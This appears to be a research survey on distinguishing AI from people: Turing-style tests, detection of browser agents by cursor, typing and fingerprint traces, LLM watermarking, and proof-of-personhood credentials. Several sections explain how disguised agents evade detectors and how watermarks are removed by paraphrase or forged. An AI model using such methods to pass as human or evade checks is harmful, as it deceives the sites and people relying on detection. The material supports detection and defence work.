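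A total variation (TV) distance of 0.55 still leaves a lot of overlap between humans and AIs. If GPTZero misclassified humans and AIs at equal rates, it would wrongly flag 23% of people, far too many for a site whose visitors are mostly human. Desai and colleagues reported detecting 97% of AI text in finished documents with almost no false positives, but documents contain much more text than these conversations. A typical five-minute conversation had eight messages, and the respondent wrote about half of them.

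The test conditions also favoured the machine judges in some ways. GPT-5.5 and Opus 4.6 are newer than all the models they were judging, and may have seen those models' output in training. Jones and Bergen published their transcripts, so the judges could have been trained on the test itself. All the persona-prompted models played much the same character. The interrogators were trying to expose an AI, so these transcripts probably contain more evidence than an ordinary chat would.

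*Beyond pass or fail* provides a separate check with a newer model. Its researchers collected short written answers to questions about stories involving lies, irony and misunderstandings, and asked more than 3,800 people to judge them in pairs. They also trained a simple statistical model to identify the human answer using features such as length, punctuation and typos. Its accuracy was 98.3% for pairs with a GPT-4 answer and 92.5% for pairs with a GPT-5 answer. By the same bound, the GPT-5 figure implies a TV of at least 0.61. As a judge, GPT-5 had a d′ of about 2 on both tasks, far above people.

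The fall from 98.3% to 92.5% indicates that GPT-5's answers were closer to people's, at least on the features measured. It is hard to say whether the trend has continued, because the newest model in any of these experiments is ChatGPT 5.2, which the Finnish researchers tested in May 2026, and stronger models have come out since.

### When AI judges fail

Zhang, Pavarino and colleagues (2026), in *Turing-like tests for language and vision demonstrate a narrowing gap*, ran 72,191 tests with 1,916 human judges and ten AI judges. The tests covered six tasks, from captioning pictures to holding a conversation. Even simple AI judges generally did better than people, but their preprint *Can Machines Imitate Humans?* shows that in conversation the AI judges' lead depended on familiarity with the particular AI.

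People who read whole conversations classed 47% of AI speakers as AI, but also 34% of human speakers, for an advantage (detection rate minus false positive rate) of 0.13. A basic classifier that saw one sentence at a time had a detection rate of 67% and a false positive rate of 35%, for an advantage of 0.32. Such classifiers did slightly worse than people when tested on AIs absent from their training data. A website that relies on one faces the same problem whenever a new model comes out, because the classifier has not been trained on that model.

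The classifier also used different cues than people did. Blenderbot, an older chatbot, was the hardest AI for people to detect and the easiest for the classifier. When two copies of Blenderbot talked to each other, people judged the speakers human 67% of the time, compared with 64% when two real people talked.

In another study, chatbots asked the questions and almost never recognised an AI. *When machines judge humanness* (2026) describes 238 tests in which seven chatbots, including ChatGPT 4.5 and Claude 3.7 Sonnet, each put up to ten questions to a hidden human or AI. They correctly identified an AI only three times. Agarwal (2026), in *AI chatbots are so good at pretending to be human*, gives the count as three in 98 tests, or about 3%.

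This seems to contradict *Inverse Turing Bench*, but the two tasks differ. Judges in *Inverse Turing Bench* must call one of two conversations AI, whereas these chatbots judged one respondent at a time and could call everybody human. They nearly did, giving human respondents an average probability of 0.78 of being human and AIs 0.88. The judges were also older models. On the pairs in *Inverse Turing Bench*, GPT-4 scored 48% and Claude Opus 4.1 about 60%, well below the models of 2026.

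People are sometimes better at telling AI from humans when they can ask questions. *GPT-4 is judged more human than humans* (2024) found that people who only read a transcript were less accurate than interrogators who had taken part in the conversation. In a study by Zhang and colleagues, live interrogators identified GPT-3.5 every time, even when the human respondent was trying to pass as the AI. When the researchers switched to Llama 3 70B with its safeguards disabled, interrogators began to make mistakes. Some of their earlier success had probably come from GPT-3.5's tendency to say it was an AI when asked something sensitive.

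### Speech and video

A voice gives judges more evidence than text does, and in the most thorough test so far it usually revealed the machines. For *Human or Machine?*, volunteers recorded short conversations with nine speech systems, including GPT-4o and Gemini 2.5 Pro, and 397 people judged the recordings. Listeners took the systems for human between 7% and 31% of the time, and real people for human 87% of the time in English and 70% in Chinese. Even the smallest gap between those figures, 39 percentage points, is three times the advantage that human judges had in the written conversations of Zhang and colleagues.

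The systems were recognizable mainly by their voices, which had too regular a rhythm and few of the breaths, hesitations and "ums" of ordinary speech. Raters scored them close to people on logic and on remembering what had been said. Listeners who knew AI well were right 79% of the time, compared with 64% for those who knew it least.

The researchers evened out the pauses between speakers in the recordings and discarded conversations in which a system admitted to being an AI, so an AI might be easier to detect on a live call. However, a poor phone connection can hide the absence of breathing sounds. All nine systems date from 2025 or earlier, and speech systems trained on more natural conversation could lose the faults that listeners noticed.

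None of these experiments tested live video. A video call gives an AI more to get right, such as where it looks while listening and how its face moves when someone interrupts. Impressive clips from companies that sell talking avatars are weak evidence that an avatar would fool a suspicious caller, because the companies choose which clips to show and the audience usually knows that the face is artificial. A proper test would mix avatars with real people on live calls and count how often judges accused the real people of being fake.

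## Do clicks, typing and browser traces still give AI agents away?

Most visitors to a website click, scroll and fill in forms but never converse with it, so a site that wants to recognise AI agents has to rely on those actions and on technical details that the browser sends. Researchers can now use these signals to identify almost any undisguised agent, although many commercial systems still miss such agents. Agents whose operators disguise them are much harder to detect.

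### What a website can observe

A script on a web page can record and time events in the browser, such as cursor movements, key presses and key releases. Security researchers call measurements of how someone types and moves "behavioural biometrics". The script can also collect details about the computer from the browser. Together, these details form a browser fingerprint, which is often distinctive enough for the site to recognise the computer on its next visit.

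| Signal | Example | What it describes |
|---|---|---|
| Cursor path | Curves and pauses on the way to a button | Behaviour |
| Keystroke timing | How long each key stays down | Behaviour |
| Scrolling | Smooth movement or sudden jumps | Behaviour |
| Order of page events | Whether cursor movement precedes a click | Behaviour and software |
| Browser fingerprint | Screen size, fonts, time zone | The machine |
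| Network address | A home connection or a data centre | The connection |

If an agent works in its owner's browser, the site sees the owner's browser fingerprint and home IP address. Only behaviour could then distinguish the agent from the owner.

The order of page events is harder to classify. Someone using a mouse has to move the cursor to a button before clicking it, so the page receives a series of movement events and then a click. Browser-automation software can click the button directly, without those movements. Their absence may show only which software carried out the click, even though it looks like a difference in how the visitor behaves.

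### Seven agents and 56 students

For *FP-Agent*, Wang, Shafiq and Vekaria (2026) built a website to compare agents with people. They tested OpenAI's ChatGPT Agent and Atlas, Anthropic's Claude for Chrome, Perplexity's Comet, Meta's Manus, and two open-source agents, Browser Use and Skyvern. Each agent made 1,000 visits, divided among three tasks: booking a flight, shopping and replying in a forum. Fifty-six students did each task three times on their own computers.

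The team then trained a classifier to sort visits into eight classes, one for people and one for each agent. They scored it by F1, which combines the share of each class's visits it finds with the share of its labels that are correct. A score of 1 means no mistakes.

| Evidence | F1 on familiar tasks | F1 on a task left out of training |
|---|---|---|
| Browser fingerprint | 0.82 | Not tested |
| Behaviour | 0.9994 | 0.63 to 0.80 |
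| Both | 1.00 | 0.93 to 0.97 |

The behavioural differences were large. People's cursors left a continuous trail, while every agent's cursor jumped to its target at the moment of the click. ChatGPT Agent, Atlas and Comet pasted text into fields, while Browser Use typed it at roughly 65 characters a second. People typed far more slowly and less evenly, and often pressed one key before releasing the previous one. ChatGPT Agent used the Windows shortcut for pasting even when its browser reported running on a Mac.

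Fingerprints did worse because Atlas, Browser Use and Claude for Chrome had identical ones when they ran on the same Mac. No student shared a fingerprint with an agent, but the students had brought their own computers. Wang and colleagues warn that people and agents may well share fingerprints in practice.

Websites differ in layout and purpose, so the scores on unfamiliar tasks are more realistic. With behaviour alone, the classifier was much less accurate on these than on familiar tasks, although some of its mistakes may have been confusing one agent with another. Adding fingerprints restored most of the accuracy, probably partly because the same lab computers and students' computers appeared in every task. The classifier could therefore recognise machines it had already seen, which a site can't do with a new visitor.

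Even the perfect score leaves the false positive rate uncertain, because the test contained only about 110 visits by people. A detector that wrongly flags 2.7% of visits by people would still flag none of the 110 about one time in 20. If agents were as rare as in Packer's count, most of that detector's flags would be wrong.

The people in the sample were also all undergraduates. A blind person who uses a screen reader may never move a mouse, and someone who dictates may enter a whole paragraph at once. Cloudflare describes "human detection" as recognizing patterns in how people use their devices, and points out that these patterns are changing. One of its examples is an enthusiast who automates buying concert tickets that go on sale at night.

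Behavioural evidence takes time to build up, as the theory predicts. The classifier needed about three minutes to reach its best accuracy, and the agents typically finished a task within three minutes. A site relying on behaviour alone might therefore identify an agent only as it was leaving. Adding the fingerprint cut the wait to about a minute.

### Bots, agents and people

Developers built many detectors to separate people from older bots, which are scripts that repeat fixed steps. An agent may resemble neither. In *What Does It Take to Detect an AI Agent?*, Choudhary, Skhab and colleagues (2026) tested detectors with only these two classes on 1,025 sessions in which Claude operated a Chrome browser. Two neural networks classed 39.1% and 34.5% of the agents as human. When the team added a third class for agents, the detectors identified every agent correctly in all 30 training runs.

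Choudhary and colleagues call the original failure structural, because a two-class detector can't represent three kinds of visitor. But one of their two-class detectors, which used decision trees, caught every agent. They consider its success brittle because it relied on features, such as missing scroll events, that happened to distinguish the agents. Adding the third class also gave the detectors examples of agents to learn from, which may have mattered more than the extra label.

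Collecting each measurement takes a site some resources, so the team also looked for the smallest useful set. They trained 9,401 detectors on different combinations of up to five of the 17 features. A detector using just two features, how often mouse events occurred and how often the cursor jumped straight to a click, caught every agent with few false alarms. Five features separated people, bots and agents with an average F1 of 0.99. One single-feature detector caught every agent only because it labelled every visitor an agent.

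These scores probably overstate how well the detectors would do on a real site. The human sessions came from a public dataset of people solving CAPTCHAs, while the agents filled in forms, read Wikipedia and used menus. A detector could therefore have learned to tell the tasks apart. The team generated the bots' data from statistical distributions instead of recording real bots. All the agent sessions came from Claude and used the automation software Playwright.

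The detectors recognized the agents by a trace of Playwright, the software the agents used to control the browser. Playwright doesn't produce the stream of small movements that a physical mouse does. The detectors still caught every agent when Choudhary and colleagues had the agents replay recordings of real people's cursor movements. They call the signal "a browser-automation artifact, not evidence of agent reasoning". A simple script that used Playwright could leave the same trace, and an agent that used different software might not.

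### How a visitor solves a problem

A site can also look at how a visitor does a task, which depends less on the automation software. Rmus, Hardy and colleagues (2026), in *Process Matters More than Output for Distinguishing Humans from Machines*, gave 30 short tasks, mostly from psychology, to 97 people and three AI agents. Each agent completed the set 50 times. Most of the researchers work for Proof of Human, a company that sells bot detection.

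The agents scored about as well as people on 13 of the tasks. On those 13, a classifier given only the scores had an average AUROC of 0.55, barely better than guessing. A classifier given data on how each respondent had worked reached 0.88. In a gambling task, for instance, researchers can measure whether someone sticks with a choice after a win and abandons it after a loss. In a CAPTCHA, they can record the order in which someone clicks the pictures.

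An AUROC of 0.88 isn't high enough for a site to rely on a single task. If the classifier's scores are normally distributed with the same spread for both groups, it will catch only about 25% of agents at a false positive rate of 1%. Five tasks would raise that to about 92% if each gave independent evidence, but they could take a visitor nearly five minutes.

Rmus and colleagues also tried to remove the difference by training the models, using three tasks that they could present as text. They measured how much each model's way of working differed from people's, in standard deviations averaged over several features.

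| Model | Average gap from people |
|---|---|
| Unmodified frontier agents | 1.07 to 1.65 |
| Centaur, a model trained on 10.7 million human decisions | 0.44 |
| Models trained on people's choices in the same task | 0.40 |
| Models also trained to match people's overall patterns in that task | 0.22 |
| The same method, tested on a different task | 0.66 |

Centaur passed as human in 44% of its runs, although its developers had trained it to predict people's decisions in psychology experiments rather than to fool a detector. The unmodified agents passed in at most 20% of theirs.

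For a single normally distributed feature, a gap of 0.22 standard deviations means a total variation distance (TV) of only about 0.09. A detector that combines several features can do better. The gap was also much larger on a different task, so a site that keeps inventing new tasks has some advantage. That advantage would shrink once operators had recordings of people doing the new task.

### The systems on sale

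Many websites use another company's bot detection. Ousat, Turkmen and colleagues found in *Broken Gates* (2026) that the results of commercial checks without a puzzle depended mainly on the state of the browser and the account, not on the visitor's behaviour.

Wang and colleagues also ran Cloudflare's free blocking tools against their seven agents. The tools fully blocked only Manus, which is on Cloudflare's list of bots that identify themselves. The other six finished their tasks.

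Roundtable, a company founded by two of Rmus's co-authors, Mathew Hardy and Mayank Agrawal, has compared its own bot detector with four others on the market. *Benchmarking Bot Detection Systems Against Modern AI Agents* tested each system on 150 sessions, split equally between AI agents, simple scripts and browser-automation tools. Detection rates ranged from 33% to 87%, and Roundtable's product came first. Google's reCAPTCHA v3 and hCaptcha, which Roundtable says also analyse behaviour, came next. FingerprintJS Pro and Cloudflare's Turnstile, which rely mainly on the device and the network, came last. Roundtable acknowledges that it didn't measure how often the systems mistook people for bots, and that it ran the agents and bots in their default settings.

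The figure for hCaptcha also depended on whether the agents were willing to attempt its challenges. Roundtable counted a session as caught if hCaptcha presented a challenge and the agent didn't complete it. Many agents declined to try, but most of those that did try could solve the challenges easily. hCaptcha would have caught far fewer agents if an operator had told them to go ahead.

Another seller, Resemble AI, reported an even wider gap between its own product and others. *Bot tools caught 3.1% to 14.8% of disguised AI agents* (Rijo, 2026) describes a test in which six tools had detection rates in that range, while Resemble's caught at least 98.8% of the same agents. Resemble gave neither the number of sessions nor the error rate on people. Without that error rate, the 98.8% figure is little evidence that the tool can tell agents from people.

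### Why honest agents are easier to catch

No detector can have an advantage greater than TV, so the near-perfect scores show that the TV between the tested agents and the tested people was close to 1, but not that it has to stay there. Developers build agents to finish tasks, and curved cursor paths and typing mistakes don't help with that. Language models are pretrained to match human text, but the agents in these studies moved in whatever way their automation software made convenient. Wang and colleagues observe that current agents in their standard form don't actively evade detection, and expect the gap to narrow if developers make agents behave more like humans.

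Honest agents are also easier to detect because many people use the same release, so a detector trained on recordings of one copy should recognise the others. An update may change the traces, as happened with ChatGPT Agent during the study by Wang and colleagues, but an honest agent's developer has no reason to remove them. Some honest agents also sign their requests, so a site can identify them without measuring their behaviour or browser traces.

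A website sees only what the visitor's computer sends, and an agent's operator controls that computer. A determined operator can therefore change what it sends until it resembles a person's activity. Nilforushan, Sugiura and colleagues (2026), in *Are Web Agents Still Detectable?*, found that published agent detectors accepted agents' input as human once it was humanlike enough, although the timing between actions could still help detect them.

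To pass every possible test, an imitator would have to match people on all the signals at once, including how the signals vary with one another. An agent might type convincingly but answer a long question sooner than anyone could have read it. A site can look for such mismatches, but it has trouble learning what successful imitators look like because it records them as customers. The same problem affects traffic statistics. Detection systems can count only the automated visitors that identify themselves or match a known signature (Fortune, 2026), so published figures for agent traffic may be too low.

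Imitating a person also slows an agent down. At 40 words a minute, a 200-word post takes five minutes to type, whereas an agent can paste it instantly. An agent racing to buy concert tickets loses much of its advantage if it has to move at human speed. Someone who runs 1,000 accounts loses much less, because agents can type in all of them at once.

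## Can AI output be made recognisable on purpose?

The detectors described so far look for differences that developers left by accident, which a better model or a careful operator can remove. A provider can also deliberately add a watermark, a statistical signal in a model's output that lets someone with a key recognise it. Watermarks can work very well on long texts from providers who use them, but operators can avoid them by choosing an unmarked model.

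### Counting favoured words

A language model gives every token in its vocabulary a probability, and a program then draws the next token at random. The random draw leaves room for a signal. Kirchenbauer, Geiping and colleagues (2023), in *A Watermark for Large Language Models*, use it as follows:

1. The program combines the previous token with a secret key to get a number that looks random.
2. This number splits the vocabulary into two halves, "green" and "red". A different previous token gives a different split.
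3. The program raises the probability of every green token and then draws the next token as usual.

The detector needs the key but not the model. It repeats the splits and counts the green tokens. People who write without the key land on green about half the time, so for a text of T tokens, of which G are green, the detector calculates

z = (G − T/2) / (√T/2),

the number of standard deviations by which the count exceeds T/2.

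If 130 of a text's 200 tokens are green, z is 4.2. Chance would produce at least that many in only about one text in 75,000, so this is strong evidence of the watermark. A 20-token message with the same 65% share has 13 green tokens and a z of only 1.3. About one human message in eight would have at least that many, so this evidence is far too weak to act on.

Kirchenbauer and colleagues flag a text when z is above 4, which gives a false positive rate of about 3 in 100,000. This rate depends on a random key that is unrelated to the writer, so someone writing in a second language is no more likely to be wrongly flagged. Ordinary detectors can't guarantee such a rate, because their errors depend on how the people being tested write. Repetition is an exception. If "Obama" happens to be green after "Barack", a biography that uses the full name 50 times will contain 50 green tokens from that pair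 alone. The detector can avoid this by counting each pair of tokens only once.

The provider has to decide how strongly to favour green tokens. If it banned red ones, 16 tokens would be enough for detection, but half the time the model couldn't write "Obama" after "Barack". Kirchenbauer and colleagues prefer to multiply the odds of green tokens by a constant, about 7.4 in one of their tests. When many words fit equally well, the model then picks a green one 88% of the time. A red word that had a 99% probability still has about 96% if the other words are evenly split between green and red. In 200-token news passages from a small model, about 160 tokens were green on average, and the detector caught 98.4% of the passages. Those it missed were mostly predictable, such as texts the model reproduced from memory.

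### Marks that only the key reveals

Favouring green tokens changes what the model writes, so someone without the key who sends the model enough prompts can notice that certain words follow "Barack" too often. *Watermarks for Language Models via Probabilistic Automata* (2025) points out that any watermark that distorts the output can be detected this way. The distortion might also make the writing worse.

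*Undetectable Watermarks for Language Models* (Christ, Gunn and Zamir, 2023) describes a watermark that avoids the distortion. The method treats text as a string of bits. To write a bit that should be 1 with probability p, a program normally draws a random number u between 0 and 1 and writes 1 if u is at most p. The watermarking program instead calculates u from the key. To anyone without the key, u looks random, so a bit with a p of 0.7 still comes out as 1 in 70% of cases.

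A detector with the key can recalculate every u and check whether small values go with 1s and large values with 0s. It scores ln(1/u) for each 1 and ln(1/(1 − u)) for each 0. Text unrelated to the key averages 1 per bit, while watermarked text averages

1 + 0.69H,

where H is how unpredictable the bit was, from 0 to 1. A bit that was equally likely to be 0 or 1 therefore scores 1.69 on average. A bit that the model was certain about scores 1 and adds no evidence.

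If the program used the same values of u for every reply, the replies would resemble one another. It therefore writes the opening of each reply with real randomness, then combines that opening with the key to calculate the values of u for the rest. The detector tries every possible opening. Christ and colleagues proved that, if one-way functions exist, no feasible test without the key can tell the watermarked model from the original, even if the tester chooses the prompts. *SoK* (2024), a survey of watermarking, notes that no watermark can be hidden from testers with unlimited computing power, so the proof cannot extend to them.

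This watermark is easy to damage because the detector needs long stretches of unedited text. *Pseudorandom Error-Correcting Codes* (Christ and Gunn, 2024) describes a sturdier version. An error-correcting code adds structure to a message so that the receiver can recover it even if part of it arrives garbled. In a pseudorandom code, that structure can't be detected without the key. The program takes its random numbers from such a code, so the finished text is in effect a garbled copy of an encoded message. Editing the text garbles it further, but someone with the key can still decode it.

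Under a standard cryptographic assumption, a watermark built from a pseudorandom code survives random errors in any fixed share of its bits below one half, if the text is long and unpredictable enough. With an extra condition on repeated words, it also survives random deletions. Real editors, though, don't change text at random. *Improved Pseudorandom Codes from Permuted Puzzles* (Christ, Golowich and colleagues, 2025) describes such codes as equivalent to watermarks with strong guarantees of robustness and quality.

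These results show that whether two sources can be told apart depends on the judge's knowledge as well as computing power. Suppose an AI imitated human writing so well that no feasible test could separate the two. If its provider added an undetectable watermark, the provider would recognise almost every long text, while everybody without the key would still be guessing. The earlier limits on detection still hold, but the total variation distance (TV) changes because the provider observes the key as well as the text. "Undetectable" refers only to the mark, so the watermark doesn't make a chatbot look human if its prose already gives it away.

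### Can every watermark be removed?

Zhang, Edelman and colleagues (2023), in *Watermarks in the Sand*, call a watermark strong if no attacker with limited computing power can remove it without making the output much worse. A weak watermark survives only certain kinds of editing. They proved that strong watermarks are impossible under two assumptions:

- The attacker can check whether a changed response is still as good an answer to the prompt.
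- The attacker can make small random changes that preserve quality reasonably often, and a feasible number of them leads to a response that no longer depends on the original.

The attacker keeps only the changes that pass the quality check. By the second assumption, the text eventually has no connection with the starting text, and so none with the key. A detector flags such text only at its false positive rate. If that rate is 1%, the attacker succeeds about 99% of the time, without knowing the key or which watermark the provider used. The new text may also mean something different, but a student who wants to cheat only needs an essay that would get the same grade.

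Zhang and colleagues defend the first assumption by arguing that checking an answer is no harder than writing one, so the watermarked model could grade answers itself. The second assumption fails when a prompt has only one good answer, but a provider can't watermark that answer either. They expect both assumptions to become easier to satisfy as models improve. In their experiments, the method removed three text watermarks with little loss of quality. Christ and colleagues had already proved a narrower result, that someone with fairly strong access to a model can remove any undetectable watermark from its output.

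In the main reply, *Sandcastles in the Storm*, Harel-Canada, Erol and colleagues (2025) question whether the assumptions hold in practice. They made up to 1,000 small changes to each text and asked language models which of two originals it had come from. The models chose correctly in all 4,555 tests, so the changed texts could still be traced to their originals. Automatic quality checks were also unreliable, and the best had an F1 of only 0.77 against human judgements. On average, the attacks removed the watermark in 26% of cases, but this fell to about 10% after human reviewers excluded the texts that had become worse.

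Harel-Canada and colleagues also doubt that small changes can always turn one good response into any other. An editor changing one good story into a very different one may have to produce a muddled mix of the two along the way, which the quality check would reject.

These experiments weaken the case that removing watermarks is easy, but less than the averages suggest. The 10% average covers seven ways of editing, and an attacker would choose the best. After human review, the most successful method removed the three watermarks in 18%, 23% and 49% of cases. Editing a text until it loses all trace of its origin is enough to defeat a watermark, but the experiments show that a watermark can disappear long before that, since the origin was recognisable every time. Harel-Canada and colleagues concede that better quality checks could make the attacks practical, and the models they used are now old.

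Rewording a whole passage can weaken a watermark more than small changes do. Sadasivan and colleagues paraphrased watermarked passages of about 300 tokens several times, and the detection rate fell from 99.3% to 9.7% at a false positive rate of 1%. Human raters still gave 89% of the paraphrases high marks for grammar or text quality. Ghosal and colleagues cite evidence that paraphrasing dilutes a watermark without erasing it, so it can become detectable again in a longer text. For example, if paraphrasing cuts the share of green tokens from 65% to 55%, the length needed for a z of 4 rises from about 180 tokens to 1,600. A judge could therefore still find the watermark in a whole book, but probably not in a single essay.

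*AI Watermark Evidence Fails Forensic Readiness* (July 2026) reported even less favourable results from testing three text watermarks as possible evidence in court. A single paraphrase removed two of them from every text in which the detector had found them. The third, an open implementation of Google's SynthID, survived in one text out of 59, but the detector had found it in only 20% of the marked texts before paraphrasing. The detector also had a false positive rate of 5.4%, and one of the texts it wrongly flagged was a standard typing-test sentence. Google's own detector may do better.

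### Too little room for a signal

A watermark works only where the model could have written something else. Kirchenbauer and colleagues give the example of "The quick brown fox", which almost all humans and models complete the same way. A simple line of code leaves just as little choice. A cleverer scheme can't solve this, because when a reply has only one good version, any change makes it worse.

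Short messages have the same problem. A 20-token message needs at least 19 green tokens to reach a z above 4. Even if each token has an 80% chance of being green, only about 7% of such messages have that many. A platform could pool ten messages from one account to get 200 tokens, but only if they all came from the same watermarked model.

Clicks and purchases can carry even less of a deliberate signal. A provider can tilt an agent's choices only among options that suit the user equally well. If someone asks for the cheapest flight on Friday, there may be only one right purchase. A choice between two equally good seats could carry one bit, and a site would have to watch dozens of such choices to be confident that it had recognised an agent. A provider that wants websites to recognise its agents can far more easily sign their requests, as several companies already do.

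Open-weight models, which anyone can download and run, are a bigger gap. In the schemes above, the program that draws the tokens adds the watermark. Whoever runs a downloaded model controls that program and can leave the watermark out. *Provably Robust Watermarks for Open-Source Language Models* (2024) proposes marks for such models, but an attacker who can get an equally good unmarked model has no need to use a marked one. Sadasivan and colleagues conclude that watermarking can prevent misuse only if every major model has it.

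### Forged marks

A watermark can also appear on text that the model never wrote. Sadasivan and colleagues showed that someone can send a watermarked model many prompts, learn from the replies which words it favours, and then write text by hand that the detector flags. They suggest that an attacker might do this with offensive text to embarrass the model's developer. Someone could use the same method to frame a student. The tiny false positive rates given earlier apply only when the writer knows nothing about the key, so they don't cover forgery.

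Undetectable watermarks make this kind of learning infeasible, but a forger can also edit a real watermarked text. A watermark that survives more editing lets the forger change more of the text. For example, if the detector still finds the mark after one word in ten has been changed, the forger can add a "not" or swap in an insult.

Christ and Gunn deal with this by giving one watermark two detectors. The first needs the secret key and tolerates errors. The second is public and identifies which parts of a text the model produced. No efficient forger can make it credit the model with words the model didn't write. A court would want the public detector, while a platform looking for spam might prefer the one that tolerates errors. *Publicly-Detectable Watermarking for Language Models* (2023) likewise marks the text with a cryptographic signature that anyone can verify. *Unforgeable Watermarks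 for Language Models via Robust Signatures* (2026) adds a way to recover candidates for the model's original text, which would help show what someone had changed.

### Watermarks in use

The largest deployment, SynthID, is mainly in pictures, video and sound. It puts a signal too faint for people to notice into the pixels of an image or the waveform of a recording. On 7 October 2026, Kohli announced a website where anyone can check a file for this signal (*We're making it easier to identify AI-generated content globally*, 2026). The site recognises marks from Google, OpenAI, NVIDIA and the South Korean company Kakao, and Apple is due to join (Simons, *Google's cross-model AI detection tool is finally available for all*, 2026). Google counts more than 180 billion marked items (gen-ai.news, *Google says 180 billion images and videos now carry SynthID watermarks*, 2026).

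Images suit watermarks better than text does. A 512 by 512 picture has more than 260,000 pixels, and a program can alter each one slightly without changing what the picture shows. A 200-word message offers only a few hundred choices, all visible to the reader. *SynthID-Image* (2025) reports tests of Google's watermark on pictures of this size, using 30 common alterations and a detection threshold set for 0.1% false positives. Such tests check for what Zhang and colleagues call a weak watermark, and passing them doesn't show that the mark would survive a determined attacker.

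The public SynthID Detector site accepts photos, video and audio, so it can help someone who doubts a profile picture or a voice message, but not someone who suspects that an AI is writing the messages in a text chat. It also bars bulk queries, as Rijo (2026) reports in *Google's SynthID Detector gains public access and covers 4 companies*. This makes it less useful to a platform with millions of uploads, but unlimited queries would let an attacker keep altering a file until the site no longer detected the watermark.

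Simons writes that finding a SynthID mark "almost guarantees" that AI generated the file, but Rijo points out that finding no mark can't prove that a person made it. Suppose half the profile photos on a dating site are AI-made, and the detector finds a mark in 60% of those. A photo with no mark still has a 29% chance of being AI-made. If the site then labels unmarked photos as human, people who want to deceive will switch to tools that leave no mark, and that chance will rise towards 50%.

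## Can proof of personhood replace behavioural tests?

Proof-of-personhood schemes give each real person one credential to show to websites. An issuer checks the applicant once, usually with a step in the physical world, so a website doesn't have to work out from clicks or writing whether a visitor is human. Such a scheme can replace behavioural tests where a service only needs to limit how many accounts one party controls, but it can't show who or what operates an account after sign-up.

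### One party, many names

*The Sybil Attack* (Douceur, 2002) considers a network whose members know one another only through messages. Each honest member uses one name, but a dishonest member may invent more. Without a trusted authority, members can only test each newcomer directly or take the word of names they have already accepted. Douceur proved that a dishonest member can get extra names accepted under either method unless the network meets very demanding conditions.

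A direct test has to require a task that one party couldn't do twice at once, such as a computation that keeps an ordinary laptop fully busy for a minute. Someone with the computing power of 500 laptops can pass as 500 parties. If the tests take place at different times, there is no limit on how many parties one laptop can pass as, because it can take the test under one name after another.

Vouching adds another weakness. Suppose members accept any name that ten accepted names vouch for. Anyone who gets ten names through the direct test can use them to vouch for a million more. Even somebody with a single laptop can exploit the rule if members run their tests at different times. In a network of 1,000 honest members, that person can take the test under a different name with each group of ten. Each group will vouch for the name it tested, so a newcomer who trusts the rule will accept 100 names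 for one person.

Without an authority, a network could prevent all this only if everyone had nearly equal resources, all members tested all newcomers at the same moment, and each newcomer needed more vouchers than there were dishonest parties. Douceur argues that no large network can meet these conditions.

The proof doesn't depend on whether the parties are people or machines. Even if a website could test perfectly for humanness, it would check visitors one at a time, so a ticket tout with fifty accounts could pass the test for each of them. The site needs evidence that each account belongs to a different person.

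### Enrolment

Douceur doesn't explain how an authority would make sure nobody gets two identities. *A Survey of Solutions to the Sybil Attack* says that in practice this takes a manual or in-person check, which may be costly. Phone numbers and email addresses are cheaper to check, but one person can easily get many.

Adler, Hitzig and colleagues (2024), in *Personhood credentials*, set out two requirements for a better credential. Each issuer gives each person at most one, and the holder can use it without revealing who they are or letting websites link their accounts. The design relies on two things they argue AI can't do: pass for a person offline and break modern cryptography.

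An issuer can start from a document that is hard to get twice, such as a passport. The state checks people before giving them a passport, and many passports contain a chip with data the state has signed, which lets an applicant prove remotely that the passport is genuine. The issuer records that the passport number has been used, but not which credential it gave in return. A photo of an ID card is much weaker evidence, because AI tools can fake both the card and a selfie of someone holding it.

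An issuer can also measure the applicant's body. World, a project that OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, co-founded, does this for its World ID. Torpey (2026) explains in *Your Boss May Soon Want to Scan Your Eyes* that applicants look into the Orb, a sphere that photographs the face and irises to confirm that each applicant is a unique human. The system turns the iris pictures into a code and compares it with the codes of people who enrolled earlier.

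This comparison gets harder as the register grows. Suppose the codes of two different people match by chance once in every trillion comparisons. Enrolling 18 million people takes about 160 trillion comparisons, so the system would wrongly turn away about 160 people. Enrolling a billion would take 500,000 trillion comparisons, and the system would wrongly turn away about half a million people.

In a third method, people who already have credentials vouch for people they know. Adler and colleagues consider this good evidence that someone exists but weaker evidence that they are enrolling for the first time. For example, someone whose colleagues and relatives don't know each other could get one credential through each group.

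At a pseudonym party, everyone who wants a credential gathers at the same hour, in one hall or in many, and each person leaves with one token. Nobody can be in two halls at once, so nobody can collect a token from each. The parties need no documents or biometrics. They come close to meeting Douceur's conditions, because everyone is tested at the same time and has the same resource, one body.

| Scheme | What prevents a second credential | Main weakness |
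|---|---|---|
| Government wallet | The state's records | The state decides who is eligible |
| World ID | Comparison of irises | Applicants must reach an Orb and trust the issuer with a scan |
| Social vouching | Patterns in who knows whom | One person may belong to several separate circles |
| Pseudonym party | Nobody can attend two at once | Everyone has to turn up at the same time |

Governments can build personhood credentials on records they already hold. Adler and colleagues mention the European Union's digital identity wallets and British Columbia's Person Credential as related projects. An ordinary national ID doesn't meet their privacy requirement. Estonia's card, for example, lets people sign contracts online, but it isn't meant to hide who signed.

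### Proving it without giving a name

After enrolment, the credential works through cryptography. Adler and colleagues sketch a design along these lines:

1. The applicant's phone generates a random secret s and a public key that matches it.
2. Once the issuer has checked the applicant, it adds the public key to a list of valid keys. The secret stays on the phone.
3. When the holder joins a forum, the phone calculates a pseudonym N = H(s, forum), where H is a function that is easy to compute but infeasible to reverse.
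4. The phone sends N with a zero-knowledge proof, which convinces the forum that a statement is true without revealing anything else. The statement is "I know a secret that matches some key on the list, and N comes from that secret and this forum's name."
5. The forum checks the proof and looks for N among its existing members. If N is already there, the forum refuses to open a second account.

The graph puzzle described earlier illustrates how a proof can reveal so little. The questioner becomes convinced that the two graphs differ, even though each answer reveals only which graph she picked, and she already knew that.

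Cryptographers call N a nullifier. Early designs for digital cash used similar numbers to stop people from spending the same coin twice. If the holder also joins a bookshop, the phone calculates a different N. Nobody without the secret can feasibly tell whether the forum's N and the bookshop's belong to the same person, even if both companies and the issuer pool their records. Computational indistinguishability could help an AI pass as human, but here it protects people from tracking. A forum that wants to allow each person three accounts can have the phone include a 1, 2 or 3 in the input of H.

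The proof hides only the credential, so the forum and the bookshop may still recognise the same browser fingerprint or home IP address. Software for making such proofs on phones is becoming easier to get. *World releases open-source toolkit for privacy-preserving identity proofs* (McConvey, 2026) describes a free toolkit intended for checking age as well as identity.

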